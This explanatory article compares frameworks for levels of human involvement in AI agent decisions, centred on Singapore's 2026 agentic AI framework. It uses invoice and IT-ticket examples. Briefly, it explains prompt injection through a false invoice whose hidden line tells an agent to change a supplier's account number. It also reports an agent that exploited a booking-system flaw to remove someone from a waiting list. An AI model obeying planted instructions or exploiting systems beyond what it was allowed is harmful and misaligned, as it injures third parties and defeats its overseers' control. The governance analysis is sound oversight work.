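# Levels of Human Involvement in the Decisions of AI Agents

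## AI agents, human control and the earlier scales of automation

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal a user has set. While a simple chatbot only produces text, an agent can also search a company's files, change a database record, run code or make a payment. An organisation that uses agents must therefore decide how much people take part in their work. A person may approve every action, approve only a few important ones, or just review the records afterwards. Frameworks for AI agents arrange these options as levels of human involvement, each with its own rule for when a person must propose, approve or only watch what an agent does.

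The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes an agent by its parts. The model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, does the reasoning and planning. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and the limits on its behaviour. Memory holds information from earlier steps or conversations. Tools connect the model to other systems, so it can write to a file, query a database or carry out a transaction. An agent usually also has controls, such as access restrictions and requirements for human approval, and logs that record what it did.

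Suppose an accounts clerk asks an agent to settle an overdue invoice from a supplier. The agent's instructions contain the company's payment rules. The model drafts a plan and then calls its tools in turn. It searches the mailbox for the invoice, reads the matching order in the purchasing database, corrects an out-of-date address in the supplier's record, enters the payment in the banking system and emails the supplier to confirm. It keeps the invoice number and amount in memory between steps. The clerk assigned one task, but it involves five actions, and some errors are much more serious than others. A search in the wrong folder wastes a few seconds, while a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover. An early error can also affect later steps. If the agent misreads the amount on the invoice, it will pay and confirm the wrong sum. IMDA gives a similar example from supply chains,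 in which an agent invents a stock figure and later steps use it to order far too much or too little.

### Action-space and autonomy

An agent's action-space is easy to confuse with its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and the level of human involvement. If the company removes the agent's permission to write to the purchasing database, the action-space shrinks, and the agent cannot correct the address even if the clerk approves the change. If the company instead requires the clerk's approval before each payment, the action-space still includes payments, but the agent has less autonomy. A detailed written procedure also reduces autonomy, even with no person present, because it leaves the agent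 fewer choices.

IMDA illustrates the difference with four versions of a software engineering agent:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees lists of files but needs approval to open one; cannot write to files or use the web | Browses the web, reads and changes files, with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write to files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and releases the result on its own |

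An agent that may read everything but write nothing can act freely within a small action-space. It can waste time or reach a wrong diagnosis, but it cannot break the code. Denying it access to outside systems matters as much as denying it write permission, since an agent that can read confidential files and send data elsewhere may leak them. The number of tools is a poor measure of an action-space, though. Some agents have only one tool, control of a computer and its browser, which lets them do whatever a person could do at the same machine.

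Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use nearly the same pair of dimensions, but call what an agent can perceive and affect its "agency". They accept that the two can vary separately, but argue that a designer should choose them together. The more an agent does without a person, the fewer chances anyone has to correct its errors, so its reach should be no wider than what it can handle reliably alone. They see two workable combinations. One is an agent that scans new legislation all day and posts summaries, with read-only access to its sources. The other is a powerful tool that updates official records, but only when a person triggers each step. They consider wide reach with high autonomy the hardest combination to deploy. The argument is plausible, but the curves they draw to show the trade-off are sketches not based on measurements.

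Safin and Balta also discuss reversibility, or how much effort or money it takes to undo an action. They treat it as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. A manager's signature makes a payment legitimate but does not help the company get the money back. They distinguish drafts and pending records, which a caseworker can still amend easily, from final submissions and payments, which may take a formal cancellation or an appeal to reverse. IMDA similarly notes that an agent can easily reschedule a meeting it booked at the wrong time but cannot take back an email sent to an outside party, and that a contract or sale creates obligations to other people. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores reversibility at three levels: fully reversible, partially reversible, and "irreversible or cascading". Undoing an action may still leave the harm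 in place. An engineer can restore a customer's deleted file from a backup within minutes, but that does not help the customer whose loan application failed in the meantime.

### The earlier scales

Engineers graded the division of work between people and machines long before AI agents existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their arms and sensors, particularly supervisory control, in which a human operator oversees a partly autonomous machine that does some of the work. The ten-level scale that originated in this report grades how a person and a computer share a decision.

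Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reproduces the scale in its later wording. At level 1 the person decides and does everything without help. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a complete set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it allows the person a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. At 7 it always reports afterwards, at 8 it reports if asked, at 9 it reports if it decides to, and at 10 it ignores the person altogether. The step from 5 to 6 is probably the most important one for agents, because a level 6 system will act while the person is at lunch, when a level 5 system would still be waiting for approval.

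The later wording comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), in which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens sought an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Their model grades each of these functions, whereas the older scale graded one decision. A company could let its invoice agent find and compare documents with no human involvement and still keep the decision to pay at level 5. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. A clerk who used to prepare payments now checks payments that the agent prepared, which needs different skills.

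Researchers and pilots have never agreed on how many levels a scale of automation should have. Gawron describes a five-level version from 1995, in which the system acts if the person agrees at one level and acts unless the person vetoes it at the next. Some aircraft operators recognise three levels: flying by hand, using the autopilot for short periods, and letting the autopilot and flight management computer control the aircraft for hours.

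The best-known descendant is J3016, the standard for driving automation from the engineering association SAE International. It has six levels, from 0 to 5, that describe how a driver and a car's automated system divide the task of driving. Up to level 2, the driver must always watch the road, even while the system steers and brakes. At level 3, the system drives under certain conditions, and the driver must take over on request. At level 4, it doesn't need the driver to take over within its set conditions, and at level 5 it can drive wherever a human driver could. Liu and colleagues cite the standard as proof that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. J3016 has an advantage over agent frameworks because driving is one continuous task with familiar parts. Even so, the level describes the driving feature in use rather than the car, so the same car can run at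 level 2 on a motorway and at level 0 in a side street.

### In, over and out of the loop

Policy documents have mostly used a shorter scale. The second edition of the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, which Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission published in 2020, describes three positions a human can have relative to the "loop", the process that leads to a decision.

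With a human in the loop, the AI system only recommends, and nothing happens until a person gives the command. For example, a doctor may use AI to identify possible diagnoses and then make the final decision. With a human over the loop (other writers say "on the loop"), a person monitors the system and can take control when something unexpected happens. PDPC's example is a navigation system that offers several routes and lets the driver change the settings during the trip. The example fits slightly awkwardly, because a driver who picks the route has made the decision and could just as well count as in the loop. With a human out of the loop, the system carries out its decisions without oversight or the option of human override, as when an online shop recommends products automatically.

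PDPC ties the choice mainly to how severe and how probable the harm is. It adds that an organisation may consider whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible, which it is not in high-speed financial trading. The ride-hailing company Grab reasoned this way about the AI model that matches drivers to passengers. The model makes more than 5,000 allocations a minute, too many for a person to review, and a poor match rarely endangers anyone, so Grab left humans out of the loop and kept the model's performance under review.

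One label suits Grab's model because it makes the same kind of decision over and over. Suade Labs, another of PDPC's cases, sells software for financial regulation and needed two labels for one product. It kept humans in the loop for the software's recommendations, because reading them correctly takes expert knowledge and mistakes are expensive. It kept humans over the loop for tuning the model to users' preferences.

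A single label fits an AI agent even less well. In one afternoon a coding agent might read three hundred files, edit twenty, run the tests forty times and release one new version to customers. If the company labels the whole agent "in the loop", a person has to approve three hundred file reads. If it chooses "out of the loop", nobody sees the release before customers do. If it chooses "over the loop", a person has to watch several hundred events and try to spot the one that matters. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale.

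The alternative is to set the level for each kind of action. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent and one of IMDA's case studies, does this by default. It can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them or run system commands. Approval to edit files lasts until the end of the session, while approval to run commands can last for a whole project. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether CodeBuddy as a whole has a human in the loop. Safin and Balta make the general point that adding a checkpoint, where the agent must stop until a person approves, changes the agent's level of autonomy "at that step" but not at other steps.

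A single label per agent is still somewhat useful for administration. Liu and colleagues ask users to assign each agent one overall autonomy level, and they assign any agent at the top level to their highest risk class. This helps a company with dozens of agents decide which to examine first, but it doesn't help the clerk decide which of the five actions in the invoice task to look at.

### Meaningful control and automation bias

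Control is meaningful when a person has the information, time, competence and authority to change what the agent does. If any one of these is missing, even a well-placed approval step is a formality. The clerk in the invoice example needs to see the amount, the receiving account and the order behind it, and a request to approve only "payment 4471" includes none of these details. A person given ten seconds to veto a forty-page contract does not have time to read it, though the arrangement looks like oversight on paper. On competence, IMDA mentions people who let an agent write software for them and lack the engineering knowledge to judge whether the result is sound. The clerk lacks authority if he or she can see that the account is wrong and knows what to do about it, but only a manager in another office can stop the transfer.

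The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave it a philosophical basis. The paper starts from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are morally responsible for an action when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. It derives two necessary conditions from this theory. The tracking condition requires that a system's behaviour change when the relevant human moral reasons or the relevant facts change. An image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background failed this condition, since it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and that others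 may hold them responsible for its effects. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets this condition, even though a human gave the order. Conversely, a system can stay under meaningful human control with no person near the individual action, if people designed it well and confined it to suitable circumstances. This account is therefore wider than the four conditions, which concern the person facing a particular decision. It is also harder to apply, because the paper leaves open whose reasons count and how much responsiveness is enough.

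A person who meets all four conditions at first may later exercise very little control because of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has worked well so far. IMDA expects this bias to become a bigger concern as agents become more capable. A clerk who has approved two hundred correct payments has good grounds to expect that the next one is correct too, and reads it less carefully. The clerk still has the information, competence, authority and time to check the payment, but no longer uses the time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite earlier research on a related effect, in which people who depend on computer systems for their decisions can come to feel less responsible for the consequences.

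## The four levels in Singapore's framework

Singapore's framework for AI agents has four levels of human involvement, while the 2020 framework it builds on had three positions around the loop. Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced the new framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the launch statement from her ministry, MDDI, presents it as guidance for organisations that build their own agents or use other companies' agents. IMDA treats the text as a living document, and published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated that version on 5 June. After more than 60 companies commented on the original, version 1.5 added case studies, risks from groups of agents, and advice on tracking how often reviewers reject an agent's actions and how quickly they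 respond.

The framework is voluntary. In May 2026 the member of parliament Sylvia Lim asked what would lead the government to turn it into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. In its written answer, MDDI (2026) did not name a trigger and said it would keep monitoring how sectors deploy agents. In October the government was reviewing how to adapt its frameworks to more autonomous agents, according to The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. A week later IMDA issued a starter kit for testing agents, AsiaOne reported in *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026).

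IMDA groups its advice under four "dimensions". The first is to assess and bound the risks upfront by choosing suitable tasks for agents and limiting their tools, data and autonomy. The second is to make humans meaningfully accountable by dividing responsibility among the people and companies involved and defining when an agent needs approval. The third is to use technical controls and processes, which includes testing agents before release, introducing them gradually and monitoring them afterwards. The fourth is to enable end-user responsibility by telling users what an agent can do and what their own duties are, and training them where necessary.

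The levels appear earlier, in the introduction, where IMDA explains what determines an agent's autonomy. IMDA defines each level in three sentences or fewer. It does not number the levels or say which tasks belong at which level.

### From approving every action to watching

At the lowest level, "agent proposes, human operates", a person reviews and approves every action, so the agent has to ask even before opening a file. IMDA does not say explicitly who plans, but the word "proposes" suggests that the agent works out the next action and the person judges it. It is also slightly unclear who acts, because the name implies that the human does, while the definition describes a person approving the agent's actions. Presumably the agent carries out whatever the person approves. The person steps in by refusing a request, and if nobody answers, the agent does not act. This is level 5 of Sheridan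 and Verplank's scale, applied to every action.

At the next level, "agent and human collaborate", both sides can plan and act. The agent needs approval at significant steps, and IMDA's examples are writing to a database and making a payment. The person can also step in at any time to take over the work, or to pause the agent and request a change. This lets the person catch errors that start between approvals. For example, a clerk who notices the agent matching invoices to last year's orders can stop it before it reaches the first payment. But this only works if the clerk can see what the agent is doing and is watching at the time.

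At the "agent operates, human approves" level, the agent plans and does the work, and it needs approval only at critical steps or failures. IMDA's examples are deleting a database and making a payment above a predefined amount. Every payment triggers a request at the "collaborate" level, but here only payments above that amount do. Someone has to set the amount in advance, and that one decision replaces many small ones. The person steps in mainly by answering requests. IMDA does not mention the person taking over or pausing the agent at this level, though it doesn't rule this out.

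At the highest level, "agent operates, human observes", the agent completes its task without ever asking for approval. IMDA's definition allows people to audit the agent's actions afterwards but does not require it. The definition also includes no way for the observer to intervene, although IMDA elsewhere advises organisations to have procedures for taking a malfunctioning agent offline.

The Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, has an agentic system that is hard to place on this scale. It reads clients' tax filings, company reports and property documents and drafts a memo on where their wealth came from. Staff review the work at critical points and approve the final memo, and the system makes no decisions about clients. The system only proposes if it is judged by the final decision, but it extracts figures, drafts and checks without a request for each step, which is closer to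 "human approves". Both descriptions are accurate, so an organisation that reports a level should say whether it applies to the steps or to the final decision.

In its answer to Lim, MDDI also wrote that organisations should not let high-stakes or irreversible actions go ahead without human review. On that reading, only an agent whose actions are all minor and reversible can run at the top level, "human observes". The rule is also hard to reconcile with IMDA's example of the "human approves" level, which lets payments below a limit through, because IMDA's advice on checkpoints lists payments among the irreversible actions that can require approval. IMDA offers that list as examples, so a company can still set a limit, but it should be clear that it is accepting some irreversible errors below that limit.

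### The same 200 invoices at each level

To see how far apart the levels are, suppose an agent processes 200 supplier invoices. It opens each invoice, looks up the order, compares the two, makes a ledger entry and pays the supplier. Of these five actions, only the ledger entry and the payment change anything. Ten of the payments exceed the company's limit. Each approval takes a clerk 30 seconds.

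| Level | What needs approval | Approvals | Clerk's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action | 200 × 5 = 1,000 | 8.3 hours |
| Agent and human collaborate | Ledger entries and payments | 200 × 2 = 400 | 3.3 hours |
| Agent operates, human approves | Payments above the limit | 10 | 5 minutes |
| Agent operates, human observes | Nothing | 0 | None |

At the lowest level, the agent saves very little work. Five approvals at 30 seconds each take two and a half minutes per invoice. A clerk who could process an invoice by hand in three minutes spends a whole working day giving approvals and saves only half a minute per invoice.

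Moving up to the "collaborate" level removes 600 approvals, all of them for opening, looking up and comparing. The company gives up little protection, because the clerk can still catch a mistake in any of these actions when checking the payment. Moving up again, to "human approves", removes another 390 approvals and gives up much more protection. These approvals cover 200 ledger entries, which an accountant can correct later, and 190 payments, which the company may never recover. If the limit is $5,000, unapproved payments could total as much as $950,000. A fraudster who sends false invoices for $4,900 would never trigger an approval request.

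Assuming a flat 30 seconds per approval overstates the time saved at the "collaborate" level. A clerk can approve opening a file in a few seconds, but needs longer to check a payment properly against the order. With 5 seconds for each of the three reading and comparing actions and a minute for each ledger entry and payment, the lowest level takes 7.5 hours and the "collaborate" level 6.7. The saving shrinks from five hours to 50 minutes because the 400 approvals that remain account for almost all the work.

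The last two rows also leave out some human work. At the "human approves" level, the agent must stop at failures as well as at critical steps, so every unreadable invoice or rejected bank transfer adds a request to the ten. At the "human observes" level, a careful company might audit 20 of the 200 invoices afterwards at five minutes each, which takes 100 minutes, twenty times as long as approving the ten large payments. The audit still takes less time than 400 approvals, and the clerk can do it at any time, but it finds a wrong payment only after the agent has sent the money.

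### Feng, McDonald and Zhang's five roles

IMDA cites a single source for its levels, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The essay defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It sets out five levels based on the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

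One agent and one request illustrate all five levels. The agent can use a computer, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user asks how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

A user acting as operator breaks the request into smaller tasks and works through them. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and offers to complete lines of code. It acts only when the user calls on it or accepts a suggestion. Feng and colleagues consider this suitable for high-stakes expert work and for people learning a skill.

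At the collaborator level, the user and the agent share the work. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The user might do the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent. Both add to a shared document, and the user can take over if the agent gets stuck in a loop or invents references.

When the user is a consultant, the agent takes the lead for longer but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences, such as which parts of the literature to explore further. The user can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but may not be able to take over or edit its work directly.

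The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve alone, such as a login page, or when it is about to do something consequential. It displays its plan but does not ask for comments. Feng and colleagues use the format of the final report to explain how this differs from consulting. An agent might ask a consultant what they need from the report, whereas with an approver it picks a casual document in bullet points and asks the user to confirm.

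When the user is an observer, the agent changes its plan and works around obstacles on its own, then delivers the finished report. The user can read the agent's activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot give it any other input.

| Feng's role | Who plans | What the user can do | Closest level in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | User | Call on the agent; accept or refuse its suggestions | Agent proposes, human operates |
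| Collaborator | Both | Edit, delegate, take over | Agent and human collaborate |
| Consultant | Agent, with the user's feedback | Pause, comment, request changes | No separate level |
| Approver | Agent | Approve or reject, remove obstacles, set conditions beforehand | Agent operates, human approves |
| Observer | Agent | Read logs, switch the agent off | Agent operates, human observes |

### Where the two scales differ

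The names match well enough that a reader could take Singapore's scale for Feng's with one role missing. The definitions differ more than that.

IMDA does not explain why it leaves out the consultant, but its "collaborate" level includes part of that role. There the person can take over the agent's work, which Feng and colleagues reserve for a collaborator, or pause it and request a change, which they allow a consultant. The level omits the agent's duty to ask for advice. Suppose two invoices seem to cover the same delivery, and the agent asks the clerk whether this supplier usually bills in parts. The clerk's answer is not an approval, but it may prevent a double payment. A scale based on approvals does not cover such questions. IMDA deals with them separately, through a technical control in which developers can prompt an agent to summarise its understanding of a task and request clarification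 before it proceeds. Liu and colleagues adopt Feng's scale for their own risk classification and keep the consultant level, at which the agent leads the work but asks for the user's expertise and preferences.

At the lowest level, Feng's operator plans the work and calls on the agent for parts of it, while Singapore's operator may only approve what the agent has planned. Version 1.0 of Singapore's framework was closer to Feng, because IMDA had the person direct and approve every step. In version 1.5 the person reviews and approves every action, and the word "directs" is gone. IMDA's list of main changes does not mention this edit, which may have been simple tidying, but it makes a practical difference. A clerk who asks the agent to find an invoice and then to look up the order knows why each action is happening. A clerk who receives 1,000 requests from an agent with its own plan has to work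 out the purpose of each one, and may understand less despite being able to veto every action.

At the top level, Feng's definition limits the person more and requires more of the developer than Singapore's does. Feng's observer can only watch or stop the agent, and the developer must provide an emergency off-switch. In Singapore's version, the agent needs no approval, but a company could still let the observer send it corrections partway through. The definition itself does not require an off-switch or a log, and without a log an audit would have little to examine. A company that wanted to use this level safely would have to add both from other parts of the framework.

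Another difference is that IMDA's levels always refer to a human, whereas Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever first requests the agent's services, "human or AI". Their example is a chatbot that receives a medical question and passes it to a specialised medical agent. The human is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user.

This can put the same arrangement at opposite ends of the two scales. If the invoice agent hands all payments to a separate payment agent, tells it exactly what to pay and approves each transfer, then in Feng's terms the payment agent has an operator and sits at the lowest level of autonomy. In Singapore's terms the payments run at the "human observes" level, because no human has approved anything. Feng's definition helps engineers who need to know how agents will work together. Feng and colleagues point out that a system made up entirely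 of agents that wait for an operator would not get much done. But a manager who sees a payment agent labelled "level 1" could wrongly assume that a person checks the transfers, so IMDA's narrower wording is safer for questions of human control.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Both scales assume that an organisation can pick a level. Feng and colleagues defend this assumption, arguing that a developer can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, which they equate with its performance on benchmarks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts their view with that of Morris and colleagues, who tie autonomy more closely to capability. Their levels of autonomy rise with progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's.

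Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is distinct from capability, mainly through a running example in which the model, tools, computer and request stay the same from operator to observer and only the user's role changes. A fairly weak agent can also run unattended if its task is simple and narrow enough. The five scenarios in the example are sketches, and the products they list for each level, from Microsoft Copilot for the operator to the coding agent Devin for the approver, use different models and tools, so they don't isolate the effect of the user's role. Tencent's CodeBuddy is better evidence because its users can relax the approval rules for a prototype and tighten them for a project with access to live systems, while using the same agent.

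Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, suggest the same. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that, among the longest sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, but if capability alone were responsible, one would expect jumps when better models came out. Anthropic infers that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The inference is reasonable, though session length is a rough measure of autonomy. An agent may run for 45 minutes because nobody needs to approve anything, or because somebody gave it a longer task.

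So a developer can always give a capable agent less autonomy. Giving a weak agent more is possible but riskier. If a company let an agent that misreads one invoice in five pay all 200 unattended, about 40 payments would be wrong. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework from inside a large company, grades agents separately on what they are technically capable of and how much autonomy they may have. Capability informs the permitted level without determining it, and each grade of capability has a highest permitted level. This seems more accurate than treating capability and autonomy as independent, because capability limits how much autonomy makes sense and the organisation chooses a level within that limit.

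The middle levels of Feng's scale, where a person acts as consultant or approver, depend on the agent's ability to recognise when to ask. A payment limit doesn't require the agent's judgement, because ordinary software can compare two numbers. "Consequential actions" are harder for an agent to identify reliably, and Feng and colleagues list how to do this as an open question. In October 2026, Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, described an agent that had exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove another person from a waiting list, AsiaOne reported. Few developers would think to write an approval rule for that. If the rule is just to ask before anything consequential, a developer who chooses the "approver" level may get it only when the agent classifies its own actions correctly.

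Feng and colleagues' proposed test for autonomy also depends on capability. Evaluators would first run an agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5, with the user as observer. If it fails, a person or another AI gives it the help typical of level 4, then level 3, and so on until it succeeds. The test therefore measures the minimum involvement the agent needs, which can differ from the amount its developer has chosen.

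Suppose the required success rate is 90 per cent. An invoice agent handles 82 per cent of its cases correctly alone and 94 per cent with an approver, so the test puts it at level 4. If the developer then installs a better model that handles 93 per cent alone, the agent moves to level 5, although nobody has changed its instructions or made a new decision about human involvement. But if the agent's software blocks every payment until someone approves it, the agent would fail the unaided round however good its model was, and the result would reflect the developer's choice. The procedure therefore measures a mixture of ability and design, and the mixture depends on how firmly the approval steps are built in. To measure only the developer's choice, an evaluator would have to record when the agent stops for a person, including on tasks it could finish alone.

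Feng and colleagues point out a limit to what a lower level achieves. They compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a user's approval to do so. If a simple approval is the only difference, they argue, the two pose similar risks, even though the first looks more dangerous in a test of what agents can do unaided. A lower level leaves the agent's capabilities unchanged and adds a person who can stop it by refusing, which helps only as far as that person is likely to refuse when they should.

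Feng and colleagues propose certificates of autonomy that would need renewal whenever a developer changed an agent's tools or environment, because a new tool can create new situations in which the agent should seek approval. An agent that gains access to the banking system may still be classed as having an "approver" under rules written when it could only read files. Safin and Balta object that neither Feng and colleagues nor the related literature systematically explains how developers can technically adjust an agent's autonomy or reach. Singapore's definitions have the same gap. A company that selects "agent operates, human approves" still has to decide which payments count as critical and build the software that holds them for approval.

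## Choosing a level from the risk of the task

A company can decide which of an agent's actions need approval based on their risk, in five steps. First, it lists the actions the agent could take. Second, it judges how much harm each could cause and how likely that harm is. Third, it sorts the actions into risk tiers, so that similar risks get the same controls. Fourth, it assigns a level of human involvement to each tier. Finally, it estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all limits and controls, and decides whether to accept it. Singapore's guidance covers judging harm in detail but has little on how to use that judgment to choose a level of human involvement, so companies have had to work out that part themselves.

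### Severity and probability

PDPC's 2020 framework started from a four-cell matrix, with the severity of harm (high or low) on one axis and its probability (high or low) on the other. What counts as harm depends on the setting, since a hospital's wrong diagnosis matters far more than a clothing shop's wrong recommendation. PDPC did not assign a level to each cell. A shorter guide, PDPC's *Responsible AI made easy for organisations* (2020), orders the three positions around the loop so that human involvement increases with severity and probability. This ordering works when both are low or both are high. It helps less with harm that is severe but improbable, or frequent but trivial.

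In PDPC's worked example, an online shop wants to recommend food products automatically. PDPC rates the severity as low, because customers decide for themselves what to buy, and leaves the probability open, because it depends on how good the system is. It still concludes that humans can stay out of the loop, so it based the decision on severity alone. Similarly, PDPC advises that a person should be able to take control of a safety-critical system, or that the system should be able to shut down safely, and it makes no exception for systems that rarely fail.

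PDPC also warned that some harms appear only across a group. If many investors follow the same stock recommendations, they may all trade at once and make the market more volatile, even though each recommendation looks harmless. An agent that makes thousands of small payments raises a similar problem, so a company should assess the combined risk of the payments as well as the risk of each one.

### Impact and likelihood in the 2026 framework

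IMDA keeps the two axes, now called impact and likelihood, and lists five factors for each. The table applies them to the invoice agent.

| Factor | What raises the risk | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | | |
| Domain and use case | Little tolerance of error; important processes depend on the agent | Payments must be exact |
| Sensitive data | Access to personal or confidential data, especially with lasting memory | Sees suppliers' bank details |
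| External systems | The agent can leak data to them or overload them | Connects to the bank |
| Scope of actions | Write access; a wide range of tools | Writes to the ledger and pays |
| Reversibility | Changes that are hard to undo or create obligations | Ledger entries are correctable, payments often not |
| **Likelihood** | | |
| Autonomy | The agent chooses its own steps | Follows written payment rules |
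| Task complexity | Many steps; difficult judgements | Five steps, mostly simple |
| Exposure to external systems | Untrusted content reaches the agent | Reads documents from outsiders |
| Outside provider | The company cannot see or control how the agent works | Depends on the vendor |
| System complexity | Several agents interact | One agent |

External systems can increase both the impact and the likelihood of an error. An agent can send confidential data out through them, which increases the impact. They also let in prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a document or web page in the hope that the model will follow them. For example, a false invoice could contain a hidden line telling the agent to replace a supplier's account number. To find the routes such attacks could take, IMDA recommends threat modelling, which means working out step by step how an attacker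 could compromise the system, and taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data moves through it.

IMDA gives no scale, weights or thresholds for these factors. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out that the framework sorts risks by the kind of harm, such as data breaches or unauthorised actions, while the EU's AI Act ranks them from minimal to unacceptable. Two careful companies could therefore fill in the same table and choose different levels. IMDA does say that some tasks are unsuitable for agents, and that ordinary software with fixed steps may suit them better.

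Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has a more numerical method. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes its Agentic Risk & Capability Framework, also abbreviated ARC but separate from TrustX's framework. A company rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood and sets a minimum for each. In one worked example, a research agent that searches the web starts with 38 possible risks. Prompt injection from malicious websites gets 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, above the company's minimums of 3 and 4. Only ten risks meet both minimums, and the company then has 17 controls to adopt or adapt. The method makes a long list of risks manageable, but it produces a set of controls, so someone still has to choose the level of human involvement.

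### How Dayos sorts its tickets

Among IMDA's case studies, the clearest example of choosing a level of human involvement based on risk comes from Dayos, a Singapore-based company that sells office automation software. Dayos replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The agent reads every internal IT request, judges how urgent and complex it is, and either resolves it or passes it to a person.

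Before launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake by the agent would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Typical tickets | What the agent may do | Closest of the four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Propose a solution, adjust it until the requesting user confirms, and close the ticket | "Human observes" for the IT department; nearer "collaborate" for the user |
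| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, corrections to data mappings, failed connections between systems | Read logs, query systems, find the likely cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve | Between "collaborate" and "human approves" |
| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, permission changes | Nothing | None |

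In tier 1, the employee who made the request confirms the agent's proposal, but no engineer does. A designated reviewer checks a cross-section of these tickets biweekly, using the agent's recorded reasoning and confidence score. Whether tier 1 counts as supervised depends on which human is supposed to supervise. An employee can tell whether a reset password works, but is poorly placed to judge whether their own request for access to the payroll folder is appropriate, and has a personal interest in the outcome. The confirmation also gives no protection against an attacker posing as an employee, since the attacker would confirm the proposal too.

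Dayos considers tier 1 safe because it can reverse every action in that tier. It can cancel a wrongly granted access right, but it cannot retrieve files copied in the meantime. The line between "access requests" in tier 1 and "permission modifications" in tier 3 also seems hard to draw, since granting access usually means changing a permission. Perhaps Dayos means routine requests for standard software in tier 1 and changes to administrators' rights in tier 3, but the case study gives no such rule. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) puts all permission changes in its top tier, along with external messages, payments, deletions and software releases. Each of these actions requires fresh approval from the owner of the affected resource.

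Tier 2 falls between two levels. The agent investigates on its own, as at the "human approves" level, but needs an engineer's consent for every change, which is closer to "collaborate". The mismatch is mostly harmless because the rule makes it clear to anyone at Dayos when the agent has to stop.

Singapore's scale has no level for Tier 3 tickets. Even at its lowest level, an agent proposes actions, and Dayos doesn't want the agent involved in these tickets at all. Other scales do cover such tasks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which grades autonomy in software security, starts with a manual level at which a person performs the action and the machine at most supplies information. A company using Singapore's levels should add its own "no agent" tier, or reviewers may assume that every task fits one of those levels.

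The agent still has a role in tier 3, because it reads every ticket and has to recognise a request for a security change before passing it on. If it mistakes one for a routine access request, the ticket goes to the tier with no engineer. Sorting is therefore one of the agent's most consequential actions, and it happens before any approval.

Dayos's three questions omit the likelihood of error. That may be reasonable for a new agent with no record, because any estimate of its error rate would be a guess. But two equally serious kinds of ticket then get the same treatment, even if the agent handles one almost perfectly and often fails at the other.

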